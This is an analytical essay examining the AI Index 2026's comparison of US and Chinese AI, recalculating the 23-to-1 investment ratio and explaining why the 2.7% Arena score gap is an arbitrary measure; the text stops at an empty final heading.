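# Why the United States outspends China on AI by 23 to 1 and leads so narrowly: testing the AI Index 2026 comparison

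## The two findings and the question they raise

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence that the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has produced since 2017. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026. A small Stanford staff compiles it under the editor-in-chief, Sha Sajadieh. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International co-chair the steering committee. Most of the committee's members are academics, but it also includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, whose companies build models that the Index ranks. Their presence probably matters less than it sounds, because Stanford relies on outside suppliers for most of the figures comparing the United States with China.

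The comparison comes from two of the fifteen headline findings in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The second of the fifteen is that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI models "has effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The seventh is that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China. The table lists these figures with two others from the same edition.

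| Measure | United States | China | Supplier of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Quid |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| Data centers, 2025 | 5,427 | 449 | Cloudscene |
| Top Arena score, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | Arena |

Each row comes from a different supplier with its own definitions. Stanford HAI takes its investment figures from Quid's database of deals. These figures cover venture capital and similar private financing, but leave out Chinese state funds and what large technology companies spend from their own revenue. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI models. Cloudscene counts data centers regardless of size. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings converts the votes into scores.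 The American score of 1,503 belongs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the Chinese score of 1,464 belongs to Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### Four terms

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the instructions for computing an answer from them. Training means setting those numbers. In pre-training, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. Post-training refines the model for particular tasks or better behavior, for instance by rewarding good answers.

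Inference comes after training, when the finished model computes replies to users' questions. A developer pays for a training run once, while the bill for inference grows with every user. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the Index's first chapter, notes that the energy a widely used model needs for answering questions can overtake the energy for training it within months. This matters when comparing budgets, because a company with many customers can spend heavily on inference without getting a better model.

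A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, though some researchers define the term differently. Epoch AI's *Overview* of its dataset defines it as a model that, when released, ranked among the top ten by training compute, which is the total number of calculations used to train it. This definition could exclude a very capable model trained with little compute and include a weak one trained with a lot.

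The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, though some licenses forbid commercial use or attach other conditions. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Developers can publish a model's weights without publishing its training code, and Stanford HAI found that they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The Chinese model in the table is closed, although many people have associated Chinese AI with open weights since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The best open-weight model on Arena in March 2026, GLM-5, scored 1,454, ten points lower than the Chinese model in the table.

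### How two findings became one puzzle

Stanford's own summary presented the two findings separately. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" and discussed investment later, under a separate heading, after passages on researcher migration and the uneven abilities of current models.

Journalists connected the two findings within days. In *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, published in the business magazine *Fortune* on 16 April, Rogelberg (2026) wrote that China had changed the story of the technology contest "despite fewer investment dollars". Three days later, the technology news site The Next Web reported in a headline that China had nearly closed the gap "despite spending 23 times less". Its article, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), left open whether American spending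 keeps the United States ahead or China has found a way to compete without it.

It is fair to ask why so much more money did not buy a wider lead. But saying the lead is narrow "despite" the spending assumes that the United States spent $285.9 billion and China $12.4 billion on making their best models, and that 2.7% is a small lead. The data do not establish either assumption. Journalists call the figures "spending", but the Index records money that investors gave to companies during 2025. A company that closes a funding round in December has spent little of it by the following March, when Stanford HAI took the Arena scores.

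Both articles also suggest partial answers. Rogelberg pointed to China's ample electricity supply and to a 2025 study from the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford, which found that nearly all the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers had studied or trained in China. The Next Web also cited talent, noting the Index's finding that 89% fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, and suggested that American money buys hardware but does not attract the people who know how to use it. The evidence for that argument is weaker than it looks, because Stanford HAI's talent data come from a company called Zeki, whose dataset covers 21 countries but not China. The data may show that the United States attracts fewer people than it did, but not how many good researchers China has or whether it is keeping them. The DeepSeek study is more relevant,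 but it covers only one company, and where researchers studied does not show how much they achieved per dollar.

The Index does not use either finding to explain the other. It covers model performance in its second chapter and investment in its fourth. One sentence in the performance chapter connects the two topics. In it, Stanford HAI calls the convergence especially notable because it came out of two different institutional settings, and refers readers to the chapters on research and investment. The investment chapter does not return to the Arena scores, but Stanford HAI warns there that private investment figures probably understate China's total because of the state funds. The Next Web repeated the warning and acknowledged that the real ratio might be less dramatic. Rogelberg's article gives the 23-fold figure without the warning.

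### What 50 against 30 counts

Private investment per notable model is an almost meaningless measure of what each country got for its money. The figure is about $5.7 billion for the United States and about $0.4 billion for China. But two of the three most prolific developers of 2025, Google with 12 models and Alibaba with 11, are listed companies that can pay for models out of their own revenue rather than private investment. Also, most of the 1,953 American AI companies that received their first funding that year will never train a notable model or try to.

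The count has its own peculiarities as well. Epoch AI's staff select the models by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that the result is not a census of AI models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the dataset's documentation, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- other researchers have cited it more than 5,000 times;
- training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of what the most expensive model to date cost, whichever is greater;
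- more than a million people use it each month;
- it set a new best result, typically on a recognized benchmark (a standard test for models);
- it has comparable historical significance;
- Epoch AI's staff judge it at least as notable as the other conditions require.

The boundary of what counts as a notable model is not sharp. Epoch AI's description of the dataset puts the citation threshold at 1,000, and the last condition is openly a matter of judgment. The cost condition complicates comparisons between the two countries, because a model can be notable for being expensive to train. To that extent, a country with more to spend will produce more notable models by definition, whatever their quality, and the count is not independent evidence of what the money achieved.

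Stanford HAI counts a model toward a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution based there, so a model by a joint team from Beijing and Boston counts once for China and once for the United States.

The counts also depend on when the dataset was copied. Stanford HAI used the version of 12 February 2026, and Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones. The Next Web overlooked this when it wrote that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before. The 15 comes from the previous edition, which counted 40 notable models from institutions in the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, as Axios reported in *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025). That edition used the dataset as it stood a year earlier. By February 2026 Epoch AI had added many more models for 2024, bringing the world total to 98, compared with 58 for the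 three regions combined in the older edition. Within the newer copy, Stanford HAI found that releases fell from 2024 to 2025 in every major region. China's 2024 figure must therefore now be above 30, and its output on this measure fell in 2025 rather than doubling. The 2025 counts of 50 and 30 will probably rise too as Epoch AI adds more models from that year.

Even a complete count with undisputed rules would measure output rather than quality, because every model adds exactly one, whether it is the best in the world or barely qualified. In the Index's own figures, the two have little to do with each other. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than anyone else, and Anthropic released seven. Yet in March 2026 Anthropic had the highest Arena score, while OpenAI's best model, at 1,481, was also behind models from xAI and Google. In China, Alibaba had 11 notable models to ByteDance's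 three, but ByteDance had the top Chinese score and Alibaba was 15 points lower. The count partly reflects whether a company prefers to release its work in many variants or in a few large steps.

The count shows that American institutions released more of the models that Epoch AI considers worth recording, by a ratio of about five to three. Stanford HAI says in its headline findings that the United States still produces more "top-tier" models, and Rogelberg's article presents the 50 American and 30 Chinese models as "top AI models". A reader could wrongly conclude from these descriptions that 50 American models outrank China's best.

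### The checks, in order

That leaves the 23-to-1 spending ratio and the narrow US lead. Both need checking before anyone tries to explain them, because there would be something different to explain if the lead is actually wide or the ratio doesn't actually compare spending. Checking them involves seven questions.

1. What do the two investment figures include, and how far does the ratio move once state funds and the large technology companies' own spending come in?
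2. How big is a lead of 39 Arena points? The percentage is a poor guide to how often people actually prefer the American model.
3. Does the gap stay narrow in other units, such as the months a Chinese developer needs to match an American model, or on harder tests whose questions the developers have never seen?
4. Where does the American money go? Only some of it pays for training better models.
5. How much more computing power does the United States get for it?
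6. Do Chinese developers get more out of each unit of computing power, and if so, by enough to account for the narrow gap?
7. How much of China's progress comes from distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, with American models as the teachers?

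## Check what the investment figures count

Neither the American figure of $285.9 billion nor the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion looks badly wrong as a count of what investors put into AI companies in 2025, but the two countries fund AI differently. Several of the leading American labs rely on investors' money. The leading Chinese labs mostly belong to large companies that fund them from revenue, and the Chinese state also contributes money. A count of private deals therefore misses much more of China's AI funding than of America's.

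### How Quid arrives at the totals

Quid holds profiles of more than eight million companies. It takes deal records from Capital IQ, a financial database, and fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which is better on young startups. Stanford HAI explains in the Index's appendix that Quid identifies AI companies by searching their descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". A company that sells accounting software and mentions AI on its website can therefore be counted. If more American startups describe themselves that way each year, some of the growth in the American total comes from the change in descriptions. Our World in Data, a website that republishes the Index's series, also warns that the source may misclassify some firms.

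The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion for 2025, based on four kinds of deals that Quid recorded. Private investment accounts for $344.7 billion, and mergers and acquisitions, in which a buyer takes more than half of a company, account for $214.4 billion. The remaining $23 billion or so consists of minority stakes, in which a buyer takes less than half, and public offerings, in which a company sells shares on a stock exchange. Stanford HAI gives a dollar breakdown by country only for private investment, so the 23-to-1 ratio leaves out about $237 billion of the deals.

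The private investment figure includes a company only if it has raised more than $1.5 million, counted from 2013 according to the chapter and from January 2015 according to the appendix. This difference can hardly affect the 2025 figure, because any company that closed a large round that year meets the threshold under either start date.

Two details of the definition matter more. First, the private figure covers what Quid calls private placements, which are sales of new securities, "equity or debt", to selected investors. If an AI company borrows $1 billion from a private lender to buy chips, the loan can add $1 billion to "investment". Second, the definition does not exclude state investors, and the appendix lists governments among the holders of minority stakes. The $12.4 billion may therefore already include money that Chinese state funds put into startups' funding rounds. Stanford HAI's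 statement that the figures leave out Chinese state funding is probably true of most such funding but not all, so adding the state funds back in risks counting some money twice.

Quid's total also omits the value of deals whose size nobody disclosed, which made up 324 of the 5,505 deals worldwide in 2025. The Index's average deal of $66.5 million is the total divided by the other 5,181, so the undisclosed deals count as zero. If all 324 were Chinese and of average size, China's total would rise by about $22 billion and the ratio would fall to about 8 to 1. The true effect must be far smaller, because most of the world's AI deals are American and undisclosed ones are probably smaller than average.

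Location could also distort the comparison, since a startup whose Chinese founders moved it to Singapore probably counts toward Singapore's total. But Singapore's private AI investment in 2025 was $1.8 billion, and adding all of it to China's would lower the ratio only to 20 to 1.

Switching to another database would not solve the main problem. According to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026), the series from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also covers mergers and acquisitions and includes estimates for undisclosed deals, but it too leaves out publicly traded companies and companies' internal spending on research or infrastructure.

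### Developers that do not need investors

Those two exclusions leave out a large part of the industry. The private investment figure counts a large company's money only when the company buys a stake in a startup or lends to one.

In the United States, this exclusion leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft but still counts OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise enormous sums. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 alone, more than the Index records for all of China that year. In China, the exclusion removes most of the developers worth comparing with Anthropic. ByteDance pays for its models with revenue from TikTok and its other apps, and Alibaba and Tencent use revenue from shopping, cloud computing and games. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose profits paid for its early work. The figure for Chinese AI omits nearly all spending by these four companies, though it can still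 be a good guide to the Chinese venture capital market.

Stanford HAI's investment figures for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, probably miss most of the Chinese money. They put American private investment at $163.6 billion and Chinese at $1.48 billion, a ratio of about 110 to 1. If that were all the two countries spent on such models, China would have come within 39 Arena points of the United States while spending less than 1% as much, which seems unlikely.

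Subtracting generative AI from the totals leaves $122.2 billion for the United States and $10.9 billion for China, or about 11 to 1. The ratio is ten times as high in generative AI, the one field where China's big companies do most of the work themselves. Some of that difference is real, because American investors put far more money into generative AI in 2025 than Chinese investors did. Some may come from Quid's search, which finds generative AI companies with a separate and narrower set of phrases ("generative AI", "gen AI", "generative artificial intelligence"). The search would miss a company that describes its product as a large language model. It is hard to tell whether this happens more often with Chinese companies.

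China does have model developers that depend on investors, but two of them went public in January 2026. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and its competitor MiniMax each raised somewhat more than half a billion dollars by listing their shares in Hong Kong. Together that is about four fifths of what the Index records for all private investment in Chinese generative AI in 2025, but it will not appear in next year's private figure because it was raised in public offerings. The American total of $285.9 billion likewise excludes the $1.5 billion that CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, raised on the stock market in March 2025. But $1.5 billion is half a percent of the American total, whereas $1 billion is 8% of the Chinese one. Any omission, including those discussed below, therefore distorts the Chinese figure much more than an omission of the same size distorts the American one.

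### An exceptional year

The 23-to-1 ratio is also very recent. Stanford HAI reports that investment grew 160.2% in the United States and 32.2% in China in 2025, which is enough to calculate the 2024 figures. It also reports totals since 2013, and subtracting 2024 and 2025 from these gives the combined figure for the earlier years.

| Period | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | $361.5 billion | $110.0 billion | 3.3 to 1 |
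| 2024 | $109.9 billion | $9.4 billion | 11.7 to 1 |
| 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| All years | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 5.7 to 1 |

The 2024 row agrees well with Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which gave $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion at the time.

China's 2025 figure is a little above its average of $10 billion a year for 2013 to 2023, while the American figure is almost nine times the American average for those years. The year 2025 accounts for 38% of all the private money that American AI companies have raised since 2013. The ratio doubled because American investment rose, and a small number of very large deals made up much of that rise. Worldwide, 28 deals exceeded $1 billion, up from 15 the year before. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025. Without that round, the ratio would be just under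 20 to 1.

Money takes time to turn into models, so funding from 2024 and early 2025 is more relevant to the Arena scores of March 2026, which suggests a ratio nearer 12 to 1. The cumulative ratio of 5.7 to 1 is of limited use because it counts money spent on face recognition or self-driving cars in 2016 the same as money spent on language models, and both countries spent heavily on such things. Still, the cumulative figures show that by the end of 2024 China's AI industry had received about a quarter as much investment as America's, far more than a twenty-third.

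### What the state funds add

The state funds in Stanford HAI's warning are the government guidance funds. It quotes an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion in companies across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* (2026), an article in a newsletter about Chinese technology, concludes from the $184 billion that the two countries' total capital is "considerably closer than the private-funding gap suggests". That may be right, but the figure does not show it, because it covers 24 years and the $285.9 billion covers only one.

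A guidance fund works much like a private venture fund, except that a government agency runs it. The agency decides what to invest in and can veto investments that don't suit the state's plans. The capital comes from public budgets, including taxes and land sales, and from state-owned companies and state banks. The fund often invests in other funds, which may invest in further funds, instead of choosing companies itself.

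This makes the money hard to follow. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, combined two commercial databases of Chinese investment deals with Tianyancha, which holds the registration records of some 80 million Chinese firms, including their shareholders. They started from 1,863 government funds, followed the shareholdings through up to four layers, and traced more than 90% of the money to firms that make goods or provide services. They would have missed most of it if they had stopped at the first layer, because 73% of the money went through intermediate funds. They identified AI firms by searching the business description that each firm files when it registers, and found that 9,623 AI firms had received government money.

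The estimate has several weaknesses, which don't all bias it in the same direction. The search terms were broad, including "big data", "robotics", "automation" and "data science" as well as terms like "machine learning". By this standard China has 1.4 million AI firms. Quid uses narrower terms and finds only 1,766 Chinese AI companies that received their first funding between 2013 and 2025, fewer than a fifth of the number that Beraja and colleagues found had taken government money. Quid surely misses some real AI companies in China, but a good part of the $184 billion must have gone to factory automation and ordinary software. Beraja and colleagues also warn that the deals in the databases are largely self-reported and may lean toward large, late-stage and successful ones. They describe the $912 billion in one place as money the funds invested and in another as the funds' total capital,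 which may not be the same.

The simplest correction spreads the $184 billion evenly over the 24 years. That adds $7.7 billion a year, which raises China's total to $20.1 billion and cuts the ratio to about 14 to 1. But it assumes that the funds invested as much in AI in 2002 as in 2022, which is certainly false. Beraja and colleagues found that government investment in AI had grown steadily since 2015, and they date all $912 billion to the decade before mid-2023. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, does the same. If the AI money was also invested within ten years, it averages $18.4 billion a year, more than all private investment in Chinese AI in 2025.

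Double counting has the opposite effect. Firms that had raised money from both government and private funds make up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. Quid probably knows about these firms, and where a state fund and a private fund joined the same round, the state's share may already be in the $12.4 billion. Excluding the full 52% would remove too much, because the two kinds of fund often invested in different years, but it sets an upper limit on the double counting.

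| How one adds the guidance funds | China, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Spread over 24 years, without firms that also had private money | $16.1 billion | 18 to 1 |
| Spread over 24 years | $20.1 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Spread over 10 years, without firms that also had private money | $21.2 billion | 13 to 1 |
| Spread over 10 years | $30.8 billion | 9 to 1 |

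Every row assumes that the funds invested in 2025 at their earlier average rate, and nobody has published a figure that confirms this. Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 local funds a year from 2013 to 2018 but only about 115 a year after that, as the economy slowed and the rules tightened. On the other hand, the Index's timeline for March 2025 lists a new state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. The government expects to raise that money over 20 years, partly from private investors, so although the total is more than ten times China's private AI investment, it amounts to about $7 billion a year across several technologies.

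The guidance funds may also have little to do with China's best models. They invest in poorer inland provinces, where private investors seldom go, and they back weaker firms. At the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had already produced about three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. The state-backed firms then grew faster, and private investors often followed the state into them, so the money was not necessarily wasted. But a robotics supplier in an inland province does not help ByteDance train a language model. An estimate of China's total AI spending should include the guidance funds, but an estimate of what the models on Arena cost should probably give them little weight.

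Governments also spend on AI without buying shares, so the American total needs correcting too. Stanford HAI counts about $5.9 billion of federal grants and contracts for AI in 2024. For China, Beraja and colleagues cite $5.6 billion a year of government purchases of AI and an estimate of up to $10 billion for state-funded AI research in 2018. Adding these sums and the guidance funds, at $7.7 billion, to the private money gives $291.7 billion against $35.7 billion, or about 8 to 1. The Chinese research figure is old and the top of a range, but Beraja and colleagues say such spending has grown rapidly since. Fairly modest sums change the ratio this much because, while federal money raises the American total by only 2%, the Chinese items nearly triple the Chinese total.

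### Spending from revenue

The largest omission from both countries' investment figures is capital expenditure by large technology companies, which now goes mostly to data centers and the chips inside them. In the United States, this spending exceeds the entire private investment figure. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, estimates that large American technology companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

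Stanford HAI writes that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, which looks wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion. Somebody may have misread the accompanying chart. It shows five companies on a scale that runs to $400 billion, far more than any one of them spent, so it probably stacks them, and the figure may be the height at which Google's band ends instead of the band's thickness. Or somebody may have mistaken a forecast for a result, since Alphabet told investors in February 2026 to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for that year. Anyone who builds an American total from the Index's figure will overstate it by about $60 billion.

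The $420 billion figure also depends on a judgment about what counts as AI infrastructure, since Amazon builds warehouses too and every large cloud company buys servers for ordinary work. Some of the money also goes abroad. The Index's timeline for 2025 lists promises by Microsoft to spend $17.5 billion on AI infrastructure in India and by Google to spend $6.4 billion on data centers in Germany. The figure therefore covers spending by American companies rather than spending in the United States, which is probably the right measure for comparing developers.

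There is no equally good total for China, but for the ratio to stay at 23 to 1, Chinese companies would have had to spend only $18 billion. In February 2025 Alibaba alone pledged at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. If Alibaba spent the money evenly, it accounted for nearly all of the $18 billion, before counting ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, the telecom companies or the state. The ratio for capital expenditure must therefore be well below 23 to 1.

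How far below is harder to establish, partly because ByteDance is privately held and does not publish full accounts. If ByteDance and Tencent together spent as much as Alibaba, the three companies spent about $35 billion in total and the ratio is 12 to 1. If each of them spent as much as Alibaba, the ratio is 8 to 1.

The Chinese state also builds AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI counts 85 in China that are public or shared between state and private owners, compared with 41 in all of North America. It does not report what they cost, and the machines vary too much in size to estimate this from the count. As a rough upper guess, if state bodies, telecom companies and everyone else in China together spent as much as the higher of the two estimates for the three internet companies, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1.

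The ratio of American to Chinese capital expenditure has probably risen again in 2026. Alphabet's forecast implies that its capital expenditure would roughly double in a year. To keep pace, Chinese companies would have had to double theirs while American export controls limited which chips they could buy.

Adding capital expenditure to private investment counts some American money twice. An AI lab raises money from investors and pays a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company uses that income to build data centers. The same dollar can count as both an investment in the lab and the cloud company's capital expenditure. The problem is smaller in China, where a company like Alibaba builds mostly for its own models and customers, and investors supply little of the money. So the simple sum for the United States, about $706 billion, is too high by an amount that depends on how much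 of the labs' money was spent on renting computers.

### What a dollar buys, and a range for the ratio

All these ratios convert yuan into dollars at the market exchange rate. Across the whole Chinese economy, a dollar changed into yuan buys about twice as much as it does in the United States. Adjusting AI spending by that amount would halve every ratio, taking the uncorrected 23 to 1 below 12 to 1, but this is too large a correction because not everything AI companies buy is cheaper in China. Engineers' salaries, construction and often electricity are, but advanced chips sell on a world market, and Chinese buyers may pay more for them because of the export controls. If half of Chinese spending went on things that cost half as much as in the United States and half on things that cost the same, each dollar spent in China would buy as much as $1.50 in the United States. The 23 to 1 would become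 15 to 1, and the 14 to 1 with guidance funds would become 9 to 1. Spending by a company that buys almost nothing but chips would need almost no adjustment.

At market exchange rates, a defensible estimate of the ratio of American to Chinese AI spending in 2025 is between about 4 to 1 and about 14 to 1, counting companies and investors in both countries and the Chinese state. The low end compares only capital expenditure and uses the generous guess for the rest of China. The high end adds private investment to capital expenditure, ignores the double counting in the American figures, assumes that ByteDance and Tencent together spent only as much as Alibaba, and gives the guidance funds their smallest weight. A reasonable working figure is between 8 to 1 and 10 to 1, though it depends on Alibaba's pledge and on a guess about its two main competitors. Lower prices in China are a reason to prefer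 the bottom of the range.

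## Read the 2.7% gap correctly

Stanford HAI got the 2.7% by dividing the 39-point gap between the top US and Chinese models by the Chinese model's Arena score. A percentage of an Arena score means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. The 39-point gap is more informative because it implies that voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview about 56% of the time.

### From votes to scores

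Visitors to Arena write their own questions and can continue the conversation with two anonymous models before they vote for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the method, explains that it is hard to get many different people to apply one marking scheme. Voters don't need one to choose the better of two answers.

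Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors who have not all played each other. It assigns each AI model a strength, assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths, and finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This takes the strength of opponents into account, whereas ranking by share of wins would favor a model that mostly met weak ones. Claude and Dola-Seed can be compared even if they rarely met, through votes against opponents they share.

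The site began in 2023 with the Elo system from chess, which updates the ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve or decline. A released model usually stays the same, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that founded the site, gives this as a reason for switching to Bradley–Terry. On the published scale, if *d* is model A's score minus model B's, A's expected share of the votes is

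$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Two models with equal scores get 50% each. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or 91%.

The scores in the AI Index also include an adjustment called style control. Voters tend to favor long answers with a lot of formatting, so a model can gain votes by writing more without being more accurate. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added four differences between each pair of answers to the calculation: length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The program estimates how many votes each difference wins and credits those votes to style instead of to the model. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

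When a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better, style control may take away credit that the model deserved, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. With style control, the 56% estimates how people would vote if Claude's and Dola-Seed's answers were equally long and similarly formatted, which may differ from how they actually voted.

### What 39 points means

For a gap of 39 points, the exponent in the formula is −39/400, or −0.0975. Ten to that power is 0.80, and 1 divided by 1.80 is 0.556. The table applies the same calculation to earlier gaps. The 2023 scores come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) and *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), and the later ones from Stanford HAI.

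| Date | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap in points | Expected US share of votes | Gap as % of Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2023 | GPT-4, 1,274 | ChatGLM-6B, 918 | 356 | 89% | 38.8% |
| 22 May 2023 | GPT-4, 1,225 | ChatGLM-6B, 921 | 304 | 85% | 33.0% |
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | 51% | 0.4% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 56% | 2.7% |

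The 56% includes half of all ties, because LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that 18.7% of about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". If those shares still hold and both kinds count as ties, about 38 of every 100 votes would go to Claude, 27 to Dola-Seed and the rest to neither.

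The site's 39-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in 2026 was smaller than the gap between two versions of GPT-4 in December 2023, when the March version was 49 points ahead of the June version. In March 2026, OpenAI's best model was closer to ByteDance's, which it led by 17 points, than to Anthropic's, which it trailed by 22.

The lead is probably not a statistical accident, though. Stanford HAI does not give margins of error for the two scores, but LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's ranking software, includes an example in which the top ten models have margins of roughly 6 to 16 points either way. With margins like those, a 39-point gap is a real difference, though a gap of 5 points could not be told apart from a tie.

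### Why the percentage is arbitrary

The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between models' strengths. Adding 50 or 5,000 points to every model's score would not change any predicted vote. Arena multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them resemble chess ratings. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls this transformation "purely cosmetic".

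The 2.7% gap is 39 divided by 1,464, and it depends on the constant added to both scores. Without the added 1,000, the scores would be 503 and 464, and the same 39 points would be a gap of 8.4%. Subtracting 1,400 from the current scores would leave 103 and 64, a gap of 61%. Voters would prefer Claude 56% of the time in all three cases. Temperatures have the same problem. In Celsius, 20° is twice 10°, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°, and the warmer one is only 36% higher.

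The level of the scores also shifts when Arena changes its method or the set of votes. In late May 2023, the site gave GPT-4 a score of 1,225, but in the data that Stanford HAI downloaded in March 2026, OpenAI's best model of early 2023 has 1,322. The original DeepSeek-R1 has 1,400 in the AI Index, while an updated version has 1,074 in the LMArena example, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has only 1,124. The updated R1 scores 326 points lower than the original because the example used different votes and a simpler calculation.

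Stanford HAI writes in its chapter highlights that the gap stayed "in the single digits" over the past year, meaning below 10%. This offers little reassurance, because a single-digit gap can mean anything from an even split of votes to a roughly two-to-one preference for the leading model. For example, 9% of Dola-Seed's score is 132 points, and a model with that lead would win 68% of the votes.

### How 17.5 to 31.6 became 2.7

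Much of the drama in the reporting comes from comparing the 2.7% with two older, unrelated figures. The Next Web wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are gaps on two benchmarks, reported in the previous year's AI Index as 17.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects, and 31.6 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. That report dated both gaps to the end of 2023, not May.

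A gap of 17.5 percentage points on MMLU means that the American model answered 17.5 more questions correctly out of every 100 than the Chinese one did. The 2.7% is a ratio of two ratings, not a difference in correct answers. Because the two figures measure different things, it makes no sense to subtract one from the other or to say that the first fell to the second.

Arena already existed in May 2023, so its scores allow a fair comparison. On its scale, the gap fell from more than 300 points to 39, and the expected American share of votes fell from at least 85% to 56%. In Stanford HAI's own unit, the gap shrank from at least 33% to 2.7%, an even larger drop than the spliced version suggests.

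However, the starting point exaggerates China's weakness. ChatGLM-6B was a small model from Tsinghua University with about six billion parameters. Baidu had launched its much larger Ernie Bot that March, but no Baidu model appears in either of the May tables. The 2023 Arena gap therefore compared OpenAI's best model with the best Chinese model available on the site.

Comparing gaps over time also requires voters to keep judging the same way. They became stricter in one respect. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month in 2024. But when voters chose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. This is some evidence that the comparisons are stable, at least up to August 2024.

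### The gap since DeepSeek-R1

Most of the narrowing had happened by February 2025, when R1 was China's best model and the gap was 5 points. Thirteen months later, the gap was 39 points, almost eight times as large. The Next Web ended its article by calling the performance gap "2.7% and shrinking", but in the same unit it had risen from 0.4%. Two dates can't establish a trend, and Stanford HAI reports that the gap fluctuated in between. Still, a reader told only that the gap had "effectively closed" would not expect this increase.

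Stanford HAI also describes R1's achievement in three ways within one chapter. In the highlights, it writes that R1 "briefly matched" the top American model. In the passage comparing the two countries, it puts R1 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. A page later, in the passage on the leading companies, it writes that DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems. The first two descriptions are compatible, since a 5-point gap is within the usual margin of error. But "surpassed" doesn't fit a score of 1,400 against 1,405, though R1 may have been ahead on another day or before style control.

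The highlights make the stronger claim that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but the passage comparing the countries gives no date or score for a Chinese lead. It would be safer to say that the best Chinese models came within the margin of error in early 2025.

### Private tests and unequal access

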